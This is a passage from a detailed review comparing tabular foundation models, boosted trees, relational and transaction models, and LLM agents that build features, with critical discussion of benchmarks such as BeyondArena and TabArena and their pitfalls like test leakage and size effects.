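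Flattening therefore seems to lose less in practice than the example of Alder and Birch might suggest. Following longer chains of keys didn't reliably help TabPFN-Rel either, so many of the useful signals are probably in tables only a few links from the customer or product.

RelArena-α cannot show how trees compare, because its only tree model is a LightGBM that is given no linked tables. Hayler and colleagues leave testing trees with automatically built columns to future work. They also criticize the field for weak baselines. In one group of RelBench v2 tasks, they found that LightGBM had received only missing values at test time, which explained its AUC of exactly 0.5.

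A comparison of this kind exists for five tasks from another benchmark, 4DBInfer. In results collected by Hudovernik and colleagues, XGBoost with automatic columns has an average AUC of 0.744. RDBLearn, which gives automatic columns to a tabular foundation model, has 0.786, and KumoRFM-2 has 0.800. If the two sets of automatic columns were about equally good, three quarters of KumoRFM-2's lead over XGBoost came from using a better predictor and one quarter from reading the links directly. On RelBench's hand-built columns, by contrast, a foundation model had no advantage over LightGBM, perhaps because a better predictor helps less when the columns are already good.

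Reading the links between tables directly helps most when labelled examples are scarce. For *RT-J*, Ranjan, Kothapalli and colleagues (2026) trained RT-PluRel further on tasks from 523 real databases. They compared the resulting model, RT-J, with LightGBM and TabICLv2, which received columns from an automatic tool or an AI agent. On numerical tasks, RT-J had a lower error with 15 labelled examples than any rival had with 225. The best rival needed about 2,300 examples to beat RT-J's result with 225.

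On yes-or-no tasks, RT-J led by 0.031 AUC with the fewest examples, but the best rival matched it at the largest context size. LightGBM ran with default settings and did worse than TabICLv2 at every size, so the comparison with trees was an easy one for RT-J. Without fine-tuning, RT-J's best average was 0.745, below the 0.756 of LightGBM with hand-built columns, even though RT-J had the same advantage on Formula 1 as KumoRFM-2. Fine-tuning for each task raised its average to 0.790.

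RT-J could be very useful to a firm with a new product and a few dozen outcomes, while a bank with tens of thousands of past invoices needs it less. SAP has an interest in both approaches through its part in RT-J and its purchase of Prior Labs.

### Names, codes and text

A person can learn something about a column from a name like "credit limit", but the early versions of TabPFN and TabICL ignored column names. They also turned categories into arbitrary numbers, so they treated the payment terms "net 30" and "30 days net" as no more alike than any other two categories.

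*ConTextTab* (Spinaci, Polewczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes SAP's attempt to fix this. ConTextTab passes every text cell and column name through a small language model, which turns phrases with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. It encodes the day, month and year of each date separately, so that it can learn about holidays as well as the passage of time. SAP trained it on 2.18 million real tables, because artificial tables have no meaningful names. It was competitive with the leading models on general benchmarks. It set a new record on CARTE, a collection of text-rich tables, and did especially well with few training rows.

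Ranjan and colleagues measured the value of names more directly by shuffling RT-J's table and column names while leaving the data alone. This lowered its AUC by up to 0.021, and the loss grew as the model received more examples, so names evidently carry information that the examples don't replace. But shuffled names are misleading, so the test may overstate the loss from having no names at all.

SALT is a poor dataset for studying the meaning of cells, because SAP encrypted all the categories in it to protect the company and its customers. *SALT-KG* (2026) restores some meaning by adding written descriptions of the fields, such as what a sales group is, but the encrypted data still doesn't show whether a product was a turbine or a cardboard box.

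On STRABLE, the benchmark of tables with text, the best encoding was TF-IDF, a decades-old method that counts pieces of text and gives more weight to rare ones. It doesn't capture that "lorry" and "truck" mean the same thing. Yet with TF-IDF columns, the standard TabPFN-3.5 beat all previously published results, including those of models that read text directly, such as SAP-RPT-1, a newer SAP model. The versions of TabPFN-3.5 that read text directly did better still. Understanding language seems to help, but a strong predictor can come close with simple text columns, and boosted trees can use TF-IDF columns too.

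The value of text also varies greatly between tasks. Removing text from TabPFN-Rel lowered the model's rating on RelArena-α from 1821 to 1706, but two of the 21 tasks account for most of the drop.

### The order of events

Suppose two bank cards each show three $1 purchases and one $900 television on the same day, so their daily totals are identical. On one card, the small purchases come first, all within five minutes, and the television follows immediately. That could be a thief checking that a stolen card works. On the other card, the television comes first, and the owner makes the small purchases through the afternoon.

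*TREASURE* (2025), which presents Visa's payment foundation model, argues that general tabular foundation models miss this kind of pattern. They learn how columns relate, but they have no built-in way to learn how each row depends on the rows before it. TREASURE learns to predict each cardholder's next transaction from the earlier ones. Visa trained TREASURE on six billion card transactions, according to *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow.

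This training needs no fraud labels, which are scarce, because the model learns by predicting each transaction from the ones before it. It predicts a probability distribution for the amount and represents each merchant as a learned list of numbers. That list can gain meaning from the purchases that tend to come before and after the merchant's, much as a word does from its neighbours in a sentence.

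*TransactionGPT* (2025), also from Visa, describes three connected transformers that handle, respectively, the fields of a transaction, the transaction as a whole, and the sequence of transactions. *CADENCE* lists Nubank, the Brazilian digital bank, and the fraud-detection firm Featurespace among the other companies that have pretrained models on consumers' transactions and then fine-tuned them for particular tasks.

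Any claim that such a model beats trees depends on which columns the trees receive. A tree given only the current transaction has no information about the three $1 purchases, but a column that counts purchases in the last five minutes would include them. *ID2Pattern* (2026), a paper on a model for transaction risk, includes suitable baselines, namely boosted trees given the current event and statistics of its history, and a version that updates its trees as patterns change.

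Pretraining on sequences doesn't guarantee a large gain, either. PRAGMA, another transaction model discussed in *CADENCE*, only modestly improved predictions of whether a subscription payment would repeat next month. Making the model a hundred times larger barely changed the gain, and adding a pretrained text encoder made almost no difference. Subscription payments are already easy to predict from the previous month's, and fraud may leave more room for improvement.

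### Networks that supply columns to trees

A company can use a sequence model and boosted trees together. The sequence model condenses each customer's history into, say, 64 numbers, which the company adds as columns to the table that LightGBM already uses. This gives the trees information about order and meaning that would be hard to write into columns by hand, and the rest of the system can stay unchanged.

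Language models can supply columns in the same way. *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (Kang, Ram and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which such columns made XGBoost more accurate. In *Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings* (Schindler, Schambach and Höhne at SAP, 2026), a language model reads a sample of a table's rows before it encodes each row, which helps it work out what an ambiguous entry means in that table. The resulting columns substantially improved other predictors on tables rich in meaning, particularly with little training data.

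Relational models can also supply inputs to other models. KumoRFM-2, for example, can return its numerical description of a customer as well as a prediction. *NeurIDA* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines the output of a single-table model with information from linked rows. Across ten tasks, this raised the AUC by up to 12% and cut the error on numerical targets by 10% to 25%, compared with the same models on their own.

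Foundation models also borrow from tree-based methods. TabPFN-Rel gives a foundation model the kind of summary columns that analysts have long built for trees, and Ranjan and colleagues used XGBoost to screen the forecasting tasks on which they trained RT-J. A company that adds a network's columns to its LightGBM model still uses a tree ensemble, even if most of the improvement comes from the network.

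## The case that AI agents matter more than the choice of predictor

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, writing code, running it and using the result to decide what to try next. Agents can already do much of the work around a prediction, such as reading column names, repairing bad data, joining files, building new columns and choosing a model. If that is most of the work, agents could lead companies to use AI widely on their tables, whether LightGBM or TabFM makes the final prediction.

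In *Tabular ML didn't die*, Innig writes that the field "was waiting for AI agents". He works at the cloud company CoreWeave, whose agent ranked first of 27 on a set of tabular competitions without human help. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* ties success to "how quickly you can generate, test, and iterate on ideas". In March 2026, three agents wrote over 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments for a winning entry in a contest on customer churn. The entry combined 150 models, and NVIDIA lists both XGBoost and a neural network library among the tools. NVIDIA makes the chips that such experiments run on and CoreWeave rents them out, so both companies have a commercial interest in people running more experiments.

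Płoński and Płońska (2026) say that people used to ask which automated machine-learning tool scored best, and that the question now is how much of the work a company wants to automate.

### Why not ask the language model directly?

Pasting the table into a chatbot and asking for the missing values would be simpler. Ding (2026), in *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, had 126 students try this on 18 public tables covering subjects such as loans, churn and house prices. The students gave two small language models, GPT-4.1 nano and mini, rows written out as text. Ding then estimated how many labelled rows an ordinary trained model needed to outperform the language models.

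In 86% of the comparisons, the table already had enough rows for boosted trees to overtake the language models. They failed to do so on only one table, an artificial one about employees leaving. Putting five labelled examples in the prompt lowered the language models' error, but increasing the number to 20 hardly lowered it further. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) likewise finds that language models have an advantage only when there are just a handful of labels. Even that advantage depends on informative columns. In *PHBench* (2026), which covers startup funding, boosted trees clearly beat language models that saw only anonymized numbers.

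One obstacle for language models is the length of a table written out as text. Kang and colleagues point out that two examples with three columns can take more than 100 tokens (pieces of words and numbers). Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) calculate in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* that 100,000 rows and 20 columns would take about 16 million tokens, but the largest Claude models accept only about a million.

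Many researchers also blame the way tokens break up numbers. *TabGemma* (2025) describes a language model whose developers rewrote every number in scientific notation for this reason. But when Garnelo and Czarnecki rounded the numbers in their tables to eight, four and one decimal places, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 stayed the same. Tokens may still cause other problems, but long decimals were evidently not the main one. The text format evidently wasn't the main problem either, because Claude almost always found and copied the answer when the researchers hid it in one of up to 60 columns.

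The number of columns mattered much more. Garnelo and Czarnecki made narrower and wider versions of 31 datasets using random mixtures of the original columns. Eight classical methods did as well or better with more columns, while Claude got worse. With 16 or more columns, Claude usually did no better than always guessing the most common class. Random mixing removes the columns' meaning, and the ability to use that meaning is a language model's main advantage. Claude was also not allowed to run code. Garnelo's employer, Fundamental Technologies, develops a competing kind of model for tables.

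A third common explanation is poor calibration, which *TabFM-Auto* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026) repeats without testing. If a model is well calibrated, then, for example, about 70% of the invoices it gives a 0.7 probability of being late are late. Calibration matters to a bank estimating its losses, but poor calibration alone doesn't lower AUC.

An agent avoids most of these problems because the language model doesn't have to read every row. The language model writes code that prepares the table, and a separate predictor makes the predictions.

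### An agent around a frozen predictor

TabFM-Auto, which Fu and colleagues at Google released in September 2026, keeps TabFM's weights fixed and lets an agent edit four functions around it:

- **Cleaning** fixes values that mean something other than they appear to. In a table about steel, for instance, the agent marked coil widths of 0 as missing.
- **Feature engineering** adds columns, such as ratios, counts and formulas from the field.
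- **Context selection** chooses which training rows TabFM reads. The agent can make several selections, some with extra examples of a rare class, and average the predictions.
- **Post-processing** corrects the predictions, for example by adjusting the probabilities to match how common each class was in training.

The last step can be simple arithmetic. Suppose TabFM's average probability of late payment is 30%, but only 20% of the training invoices were late. If TabFM gives an invoice a 50% chance of being late, the correction multiplies the "late" probability by 20/30 and the "on time" probability by 80/70, giving 0.333 and 0.571. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives a 37% chance of late payment.

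The agent starts with functions that change nothing and edits them to improve the score, testing each edit by three-fold cross-validation on the training rows. It has up to 96 tests or six hours per table. TabFM needs no training, so tests are quick, and random variation between training runs can't hide a small improvement. The agent's code has no access to the network or the test labels.

Fu and colleagues tried five combinations of a coding tool (Claude Code, Codex or Antigravity) and a language model (Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash). All five had higher ratings than every other method in their TabArena comparison. The best, Codex with Opus 5, raised TabFM's rating from 1785 to 2013 and lowered its geometric mean error by about 4%.

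The agents helped most where they could use knowledge of the subject. On a table about aircraft noise, they combined frequency, thickness and air speed using a standard acoustics formula, which helped cut the error by up to 17%. Across the 17 tables with recognizable real-world quantities, the average reduction was 7% to 8%, compared with 2% to 3% on tables where the agents relied on general statistical columns. A few large reductions pull these averages up, and the median for the 17 tables was only about 3%.

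### Who should get access?

One of the largest gains came on an Amazon table about employees' access to company resources. Its columns are codes for roles, departments, managers and resources, and TabFM can't infer from a manager's code what that manager's team does.

Suppose two managers each appear in 200 requests. One manager's staff ask for the same three resources, while the other's ask for 90 different ones. A column counting distinct resources per manager gives TabFM this information, which the managers' codes don't contain, so it can learn whether the difference matters.

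The agent using Antigravity and Gemini deleted a duplicate column and added 53 columns of this kind. Eight count how often each code appears, 13 count how often pairs of codes appear together, and 32 count distinct codes, such as the number of different resources per manager. TabFM's one minus AUC fell from 0.142 to 0.106, which means that out of every 100 pairs of one positive and one negative example, it ranked about 11 in the wrong order instead of 14.

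Computing such counts requires little knowledge of what a manager is, and the automatic tools that flatten linked tables compute similar ones. A tree ensemble could use these counts too.

The results on other business tables vary widely. These are values of one minus AUC, so lower is better:

| Table | TabFM alone | With Claude Code and Opus 5 | With Antigravity and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee access | 0.1416 | 0.1039 | 0.1063 |
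| Marketing campaign | 0.0732 | 0.0616 | 0.0581 |
| Taiwanese bankruptcies | 0.0494 | 0.0459 | 0.0395 |
| GiveMeSomeCredit | 0.1321 | 0.1305 | 0.1303 |
| Bank Customer Churn | 0.1229 | 0.1228 | 0.1225 |
| credit-g | 0.1944 | 0.1940 | 0.1978 |
| Credit card clients | 0.2068 | 0.2073 | 0.2073 |
| Online shoppers | 0.0601 | 0.0602 | 0.0605 |

Hours of searching changed almost nothing on the last five tables. Lenders have studied credit data for decades, so the useful columns may already be in those tables.

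### Do the gains hold up?

TabArena's random splits come in sets of three, and each third of a table is the test set in one of the three. Fu and colleagues ran the agent's search only once per table, on the training rows of the first split. The agent therefore chose its pipeline using every row in the next two test sets and, on average, about two thirds of the rows in later ones. TabFM reads only each split's training rows, but the agent's choice of columns could still be overfitted to the test rows.

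Only the first split is free of this problem, and Fu and colleagues report its ratings separately:

| Method | Elo, all splits | Elo, first split only |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, Opus 5 | 2013 | 1951 |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 1994 | 1843 |
| Antigravity, Gemini | 1980 | 1792 |
| Claude Code, Gemini | 1958 | 1863 |
| Codex, Gemini | 1940 | 1786 |
| TabFM+ | 1856 | 1853 |
| TabFM | 1785 | 1790 |

All five agents' ratings drop on the first split, while those of the two methods without an agent hardly change. Only two of the five agents beat TabFM+ on that split, which adds generic column combinations and averaging to TabFM without using a language model, and two are no better than plain TabFM. With one test per table, each rating is uncertain by at least 150 points in either direction, so the drop could partly be chance. The best agent also reduced error by nearly as much on the first split as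 on the others. The gains on regression look solid because all five agents still beat plain TabFM there, but the evidence for gains on classification is much weaker.

Some of the new columns also use the test rows, though not their labels. For example, the employee-access counts cover training and test requests together. A company that scores all its open invoices once a month could do the same, but a bank that must approve each card payment as it arrives can't count future payments. Fu and colleagues don't report how much of the gain would remain without such columns.

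Language models may also remember public datasets. Garnelo and Czarnecki removed one class from the examples they gave Claude, so it could not learn that class from the prompt. Claude still labelled the missing class almost perfectly on two famous datasets. TabArena's tables are public, so an agent might recall columns that worked for other people, which it could not do with a company's private records.

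### The same agent with trees and with a network

If the predictor hardly matters, an agent should do about equally well with either kind. Two studies come close to testing this:

| Study | Predictor | Elo without agent | Elo with agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | LightGBM, or models the agent trains itself | 1420 | 1469 |
| Fu and colleagues | TabFM | 1785 | 1980 |
| Sergazinov and colleagues | LightGBM | 1402 | 1409 |
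| Sergazinov and colleagues | TabICLv2 | 1573 | 1612 |

Fu and colleagues gave Antigravity and Gemini the same six hours per table without TabFM, and let the agent train any models it chose. It used boosted trees in 45 of its 51 final pipelines. The result was 49 points better than tuned and ensembled LightGBM, but 316 points worse than TabFM with no agent. This is strong evidence against the claim that the predictor doesn't matter. The comparison is imperfect because the agent without TabFM had to choose and train its models, while the agent with TabFM could spend all its time on the data.

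*Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues, 2026) treats the two kinds of predictor more evenly. The Yandex team asked Claude Code to write alternative steps for preparing data and adjusting predictions, once for LightGBM and once for TabICLv2. An ordinary search then picked the best combination for each table. TabICLv2, the foundation model, gained more, so the gap between the two grew. But the agent never saw the tables, so the study did not test whether knowledge of a company's columns helps.

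Sergazinov and colleagues also let an agent freely edit a simple neural network on four tables. The agent cost $20 to $50 per table and did very slightly worse than ordinary tuning, partly because it kept returning to a narrow set of ideas.

Fu and colleagues ran their finished pipelines with three other foundation models, whose ratings rose by 69 to 143 points without any new search. The columns are therefore useful beyond TabFM. The team did not run the same pipelines with a tuned LightGBM, which would be easy and would show whether trees gain as much.

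### Competitions with messy files

The case for agents is stronger when the data don't arrive as one neat table. MLE-Bench is a collection of 75 past Kaggle competitions, eight of them tabular. TabFM-Auto ranked first overall on those eight against 12 other agents, with three gold medals and a bronze, although other agents won several individual competitions.

In a competition on volcanic eruptions, the main table contains only ID numbers for recordings, so TabFM alone can't make a prediction. The agent converted thousands of ten-minute seismic recordings into columns, and TabFM's average error was then about a ninth of the best rival's. A company whose payment history is scattered over several systems has a similar problem, because someone has to assemble the table before anyone can compare predictors.

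The competition results don't show how much TabFM contributed. Rivals such as AIDE and MLEvolve write programs that train tree ensembles or neural networks from scratch, but they also differ from TabFM-Auto in their search methods and time limits. The agent's design clearly matters. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) reports that an agent called MLEvolver won medals in 16 of 22 competitions, compared with 13 for AIDE. *MLEvolve* (2026), which describes a different system, reports medals in 65% of all 75 competitions, most of which involve images, text or other non-tabular data. *TopBench* (2026) recommends that agents choose a predictor for each table from a list that includes boosted trees and TabPFN.

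Competitions also come with a clear goal and a reliable score. Probabl's *The path toward Data Scientist Agents that enterprises can trust in production* argues that agents are good at coding partly because a program either passes its tests or fails, while data science often has no equivalent test. Suppose a company wants to predict which invoices will be paid late, and its table includes the number of reminders sent. Late payers have received more reminders, so the column predicts past outcomes very well, but it is always zero for a new invoice. A language model might spot the problem from the column's name, which TabFM ignores. But removing the column would lower the cross-validation score, which the search is designed to maximize.

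## Where they disagree: large tables, later dates and unseen groups

*Beyond IID* describes two fraud analysts. Alice can use a random split because she reviews past transactions, but Bob has to catch new fraud, so he needs a temporal split.

Suppose a different gang operates each month for a year, and each gang commits 100 frauds through its own merchant code. One model memorizes the gangs' merchant codes. Another flags small purchases followed by a large one, and catches 60% of the fraud in any month. If Bob holds out a random third of the rows, the training data includes frauds by all 12 gangs, and the first model catches all of the roughly 400 frauds in the test. If he holds out the last four months instead, every gang in the test is new and the first model catches none. The second model catches about 240 either way. The random split would lead Bob to choose the first model, which would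 miss all the fraud by new gangs.

Memorizing merchants works for Alice because the gangs she is looking for have already struck. A temporal split would understate how useful the first model is to her.

Benchmarks for neural networks on tables mostly left out Bob's situation until 2024, when Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues released TabReD, a benchmark of tables with dates. *Beyond IID* credits them with identifying the gap and cites their work as evidence that the wrong split distorts comparisons between models. Two of TabReD's creators also built TabM. BeyondArena includes four tables from TabReD, on delivery times, cooking times, weather and route planning.

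### How BeyondArena tests models

BeyondArena collected 1,128 datasets and kept 142. At least one of four curators checked each of the 142 by hand. The team had tried using AI agents to trace where datasets came from, but the agents invented details. Of the 142 tables, 103 have random splits, 21 temporal splits and 18 grouped splits.

For each temporal table, the team chose how far ahead to test, usually days or months. It trained the models on everything before a cut-off date and tested them on the period after it, then moved the cut-off back and repeated the test. The training data stay the same throughout each test period, so the test leaves out one possible advantage of foundation models, which is that a company could add yesterday's transactions to the examples without retraining.

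Bob scores each transaction when it happens, so he already knows its amount and merchant. Someone forecasting next month's sales doesn't yet have that kind of information about next month. BeyondArena leaves out such forecasts, and specialized models still lead on them. On fev-bench, a public forecasting benchmark, Prior Labs ranked TabPFN-3.5 sixth of 29 methods, behind models built for time series such as TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2.

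The main comparison in *Beyond IID* covers three foundation models and eight conventional ones, including three kinds of boosted trees and the neural networks RealMLP and TabM. The foundation models ran with their default settings. The team tried only 25 combinations of settings for each conventional model to limit computing costs, which were about $50,000 for the whole benchmark. The table shows the leading models, with the conventional ones tuned and ensembled.

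| Model | Elo | Improvability (lower is better) | Tables won |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1283 | 10.3% | 9.9 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 1224 | 9.6% | 24.5 |
| TabM | 1212 | 11.8% | 5.1 |
| CatBoost | 1208 | 12.4% | 6.4 |
| TabICLv2 | 1205 | 9.8% | 33.3 |
| LightGBM | 1188 | 12.7% | 5.7 |
| XGBoost | 1138 | 14.6% | 2.9 |

RealMLP has the highest Elo rating, but TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2 come first on far more tables. The last column somewhat exaggerates this gap, because the default, tuned and ensembled versions of RealMLP split wins among themselves. The two foundation models also have slightly lower improvability. When they don't come first, they tend to rank far down, which lowers their Elo.

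Some of TabPFN-2.6's drops are artificial, because the team didn't run it on tables with more than 100,000 training rows and gave it the score of a default random forest on those tables. Even so, the improvability figures imply that its error was about 3% lower than CatBoost's on average.

Foundation models won or tied on about 70% of the tables. The 42 tables where they clearly lost are large, have many columns, contain columns with many categories, or need temporal or grouped splits.

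Foundation models also struggled on some tables that would have qualified for TabArena. BeyondArena has 69 such tables, all with random splits and moderate sizes; 49 come from TabArena and 20 are new. Foundation models dominated on the 49 old tables, but RealMLP beat them on the 20 new ones. The conventional models' ratings were about the same on both sets. BeyondArena attributes the foundation models' weaker results to the new tables themselves, several of which are near the top of TabArena's size range, have many columns or contain columns with many categories. Developers' long practice on TabArena's tables may also have contributed to the gap.

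### Do foundation models lose because of dates or because of size?

Foundation models ranked worse on temporal tables than on others, which is a concern for companies because most of their predictions are about the future. Table size may explain part of the gap, since 12 of the 21 temporal tables have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 10 of the other 121.

To separate the two effects, the BeyondArena team fitted a regression across all 142 tables. For each table, it took the rank of the best foundation model among 28 entries, where 1 is the best rank, and modelled it as

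$$\text{rank} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{large} + \beta_2\,\text{grouped} + \beta_3\,\text{temporal} + \dots$$

Each property is 1 if the table has it and 0 if not, so a coefficient $\beta$ is the number of places foundation models lose on tables with that property, compared with tables that are otherwise alike.

| Property of the table | Places lost, property considered alone | Places lost, others held fixed | 95% interval |
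|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 training rows | 9.3 | 8.0 | 4.7 to 11.3 |
| Grouped split | 6.4 | 5.9 | 3.2 to 8.7 |
| Temporal split | 3.8 | 0.2 | −2.8 to 3.1 |
| A column with over 50 categories | 4.2 | 1.9 | −1.0 to 4.7 |
| More than 100 columns | 2.4 | −0.6 | −2.3 to 1.1 |

Only size and grouped splits have a significant effect once the regression accounts for the other properties. The effect of dates almost disappears because 57% of temporal tables are large, compared with 8% of the rest. Foundation models lose about 8 places on large tables, so this difference of 49 percentage points would account for about 3.9 places (0.49 × 8), which is close to the 3.8 places they seemed to lose on temporal tables.

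This is encouraging for a company with fewer than 100,000 past cases. The bank whose late payments IBM predicted had 91,562 invoices and clear drift, and the regression gives no reason to think drift alone would have put a foundation model at a disadvantage.

This result doesn't prove that drift is harmless, though. A loss of three places in the ranking is still within the interval, and only nine temporal tables are small enough to separate the effect of dates from that of size. A regression on ranks would also miss any damage that drift does to all models equally, so a bank could switch to the top-ranked model and still find its predictions getting worse every month.

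The 100,000-row line is the edge of BeyondArena's largest size category, not an estimate of where conventional models start to win. Christoph Molnar's rule of thumb for that point is about 44,000 rows on yes-or-no tasks. Wherever it lies, it matters more to banks and insurers than to most other companies. Ten of BeyondArena's 22 large tables come from finance or insurance, covering subjects such as card fraud, personal loans and credit-card defaults.

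### Two tests on large tables, with opposite results

In May 2026, Prior Labs reported that TabPFN-3 outperformed boosted trees tuned for eight hours on 13 tables with between 100,000 and a million training rows. *Beyond IID* reports that the same model fell far behind conventional models on 22 tables of that size. Several researchers worked on both reports, so rivalry between the teams is an unlikely explanation. The tests themselves were very different:

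| | Prior Labs | *Beyond IID* |
|---|---|---|
| Large tables | 13 | 22 |
| Random splits | 9 | 6 |
| Temporal splits | 4 | 12 |
| Grouped splits | none | 4 |
| Columns | up to 200 | 6 to 988, with 7 tables above 200 |
| Tuning of trees | 8 hours | 25 combinations of settings, then ensembling |
| Ordinary networks | not compared | RealMLP and TabM |

Prior Labs' result is also weaker than the average ranks suggest. TabPFN-3 ranked best on average on both the nine classification tables (2.11) and the four regression tables (2.25). But its lead over tuned XGBoost and tuned CatBoost was not statistically significant on either set, nor was its lead over untuned CatBoost on the regression tables. With so few tables, a modest lead would be hard to distinguish from chance. The fair reading is that TabPFN-3, without any tuning, did about as well as carefully tuned trees.

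The limit of 200 columns probably matters a lot. Prior Labs tested large tables and wide tables separately because TabPFN-3's compression of rows can become a bottleneck on tables that are both long and wide. BeyondArena has tables that are both, such as a route-planning table with 988 columns and 1.25 million rows. When a table has too many columns for one pass, TabPFN-3 makes several passes with different columns. Above 100,000 rows, it uses a small tree model to choose the columns for each pass.

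Having more than 100 columns made no significant difference in the regression, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. The regression assumes that extra columns lower a model's rank by the same number of places on small and large tables. Most of the wide tables are small, so a penalty that applied only to large, wide tables would hardly affect that coefficient.

Prior Labs also tested the effect of table size by taking the four tables with at least a million training rows and cutting their training sets to 100,000, 250,000 and 500,000 rows. TabPFN-3 had the top average score at every size. This test isolates the effect of extra rows better than comparing different tables does, and it suggests that a large number of rows alone isn't enough to make TabPFN-3 lose. However, the evidence is limited to four tables, all with at most 200 columns.

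BeyondArena also compared foundation models against stronger conventional models, mainly because it included ordinary neural networks such as RealMLP. Across the whole benchmark, tuning and ensembling raised RealMLP's rating by 227 points, from 1056 to 1283, but CatBoost's by only 69. A test without RealMLP therefore leaves out the conventional model that gains most from tuning and ensembling. That can't be the whole explanation, because BeyondArena found that tree-based models also stayed ahead on large data.

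Prior Labs also cites results from TALENT, where TabPFN-3 had the best average rank on 14 tables with more than 100,000 rows. These tables are a poor guide to company data because they include poker hands, which follow fixed rules, and simulated particle collisions. BeyondArena left out both kinds of data.

Together, the two tests suggest that TabPFN-3 can compete with tuned trees on long, narrow tables but not on large tables in general. A simple check would be to rate the models on only the 15 large BeyondArena tables with 200 columns or fewer.

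A different design might avoid the bottleneck. *FTFM* (Grabocka, 2026) introduces a model that keeps a separate representation of every cell but lets cells exchange information only through one summary per row and one per column. With a million rows and 988 columns, comparing every pair of columns within every row takes nearly a trillion comparisons per layer, while comparing the column summaries takes about a million. Comparing the row summaries still takes a trillion, so the design reduces the computation needed for wide tables, but long ones still need a lot. Grabocka reports competitive results on classification tables from TabArena and BeyondArena, after training the model on tables of at most 32,768 labelled rows.

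### Customers who are not in the training data

Table size doesn't explain why foundation models do worse on grouped splits. Grouped tables are no more likely than others to be large, and on the 120 tables with up to 100,000 training rows, foundation models still ranked 5.6 places lower with a grouped split.

Suppose a wholesaler wants to predict whether a new customer will pay late, and has 100 past invoices from each of three customers. One of the three always orders on Fridays and always pays late. Because those 100 invoices all come from one customer, they are weak evidence about how other customers behave. A model that treats all 300 invoices as independent will count them as 100 separate examples, and will predict that a new customer who orders on a Friday will pay late too.

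Tuning can catch this mistake. If the wholesaler keeps each customer's invoices together during cross-validation, a model that relies on Fridays will do badly when the Friday customer is held out, and the search will favour more cautious settings. A foundation model with default settings skips that step. It could infer that the Friday invoices belong together if it had the customer numbers, but BeyondArena removes those numbers from tables where each row has its own outcome, to stop models from memorizing individual customers.

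For its tests of TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs put the group identifier back. This made a large difference to the model's Elo rating and its rank:

| Grouped tables | Without identifier | With identifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1187 (9th) | 1267 (4th) |
| Without the large tables | 1240 (6th) | 1288 (1st) |

TabPFN-3 gained 30 points on all the grouped tables, and Google's TabFM gained 20 on those without large tables.

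The version with the identifier is closer to real use, because a wholesaler has customer numbers and would use them. Prior Labs also tried giving the identifier to the other kinds of model and found that it didn't help, but it tested them only with their default settings. The tuned and ensembled versions that TabPFN-3.5 has to beat might have gained something. Prior Labs also seems to have decided whether to give each model the identifier by looking at results on the benchmark, which slightly favours any model whose results change a lot.

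BeyondArena had found a similar effect. Leaving the identifier in changed the ranking of the models considerably and improved TabPFN-2.6 so much that BeyondArena considers the model's official result on grouped data too low. Some of the six places that foundation models lose on grouped tables may therefore come from how the benchmark prepares the data.

Companies can't learn much from the 18 grouped tables about how models handle new customers, because only one, on American Express card defaults, comes from finance or commerce. The rest cover subjects such as voice recordings of Parkinson's patients, sepsis in hospitals and the running times of software. A lender would learn more by leaving some of its own borrowers out of the training data and testing the model on them.

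### Newer models, and another rival for trees

In September 2026, Prior Labs reported that TabPFN-3.5 ranked first on BeyondArena overall, and first in every category of tables when large tables were excluded. The model's Thinking mode won 79% of comparisons with RealMLP, the best conventional model. So when Grabocka said in October that foundation models had not yet led on BeyondArena, this was already out of date for the full benchmark.

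Prior Labs says that its new model, TabPFN-3.5, has substantially narrowed the gaps on large, temporal and grouped tables. But tuned and ensembled ordinary neural networks still lead on all three, even when TabPFN-3.5 is given the group identifier. When the large tables are excluded, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best conventional models on both temporal and grouped data. For temporal data, this agrees with the earlier regression, in which table size accounted for most of the problem.

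There is less evidence that the other new models do well on these harder tables. Neuralk-AI reports that on 16 November 2026, NVIDIA's Kumo-Tabular led the 103 BeyondArena tables with random splits, with a rating of 1576, and that its own Seldon was second with 1518. Neuralk-AI concentrates on the randomly split tables because Seldon cannot model time or groups. Seldon ranked fourth across all 142 tables, which is a strong result for a model that ignores both, but an overall rank can hide poor results on the 22 large tables.

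Some of the new models can't finish running on fairly large tables. TabFM ran out of memory on two BeyondArena tables with no more than 100,000 training rows, even though Prior Labs ran it on a graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory. In Neuralk-AI's own benchmark, where no table has more than 150,000 rows, Kumo-Tabular and five other models all failed on the same two large tables.

For a company with a million past transactions, the strongest alternative to tree ensembles may be an ordinary network such as RealMLP or TabM, which, like the trees, must be trained and tuned on the company's own data. Across all of BeyondArena, RealMLP's lead over CatBoost corresponds to winning about 61% of comparisons. On tables with millions of rows, TabM's lead over XGBoost is only about 1%, so the gain in accuracy at that size may be small.

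## Where they disagree: whether benchmark wins hold on a company's own data

A bank considering replacing its boosted trees needs to know whether benchmark results will hold on its own records. Sceptics doubt it. They say that benchmarks use old public tables, tune the trees only lightly and leave out hand-built columns, that the models' training data may overlap the tests, and that people who make the models run some of the benchmarks. Studies of loans, insurance and retail sales answer some of these doubts better than others.

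### Do public tables resemble private ones?

Public business tables are often old. BeyondArena's card-fraud table dates from 2019, its Lending Club loans from 2018 and its Rossmann drugstore sales from 2015. The credit-g data on 1,000 loan applicants has been public since the 1990s. Most public tables are also smaller and cleaner than live records, because somebody prepared them for publication.

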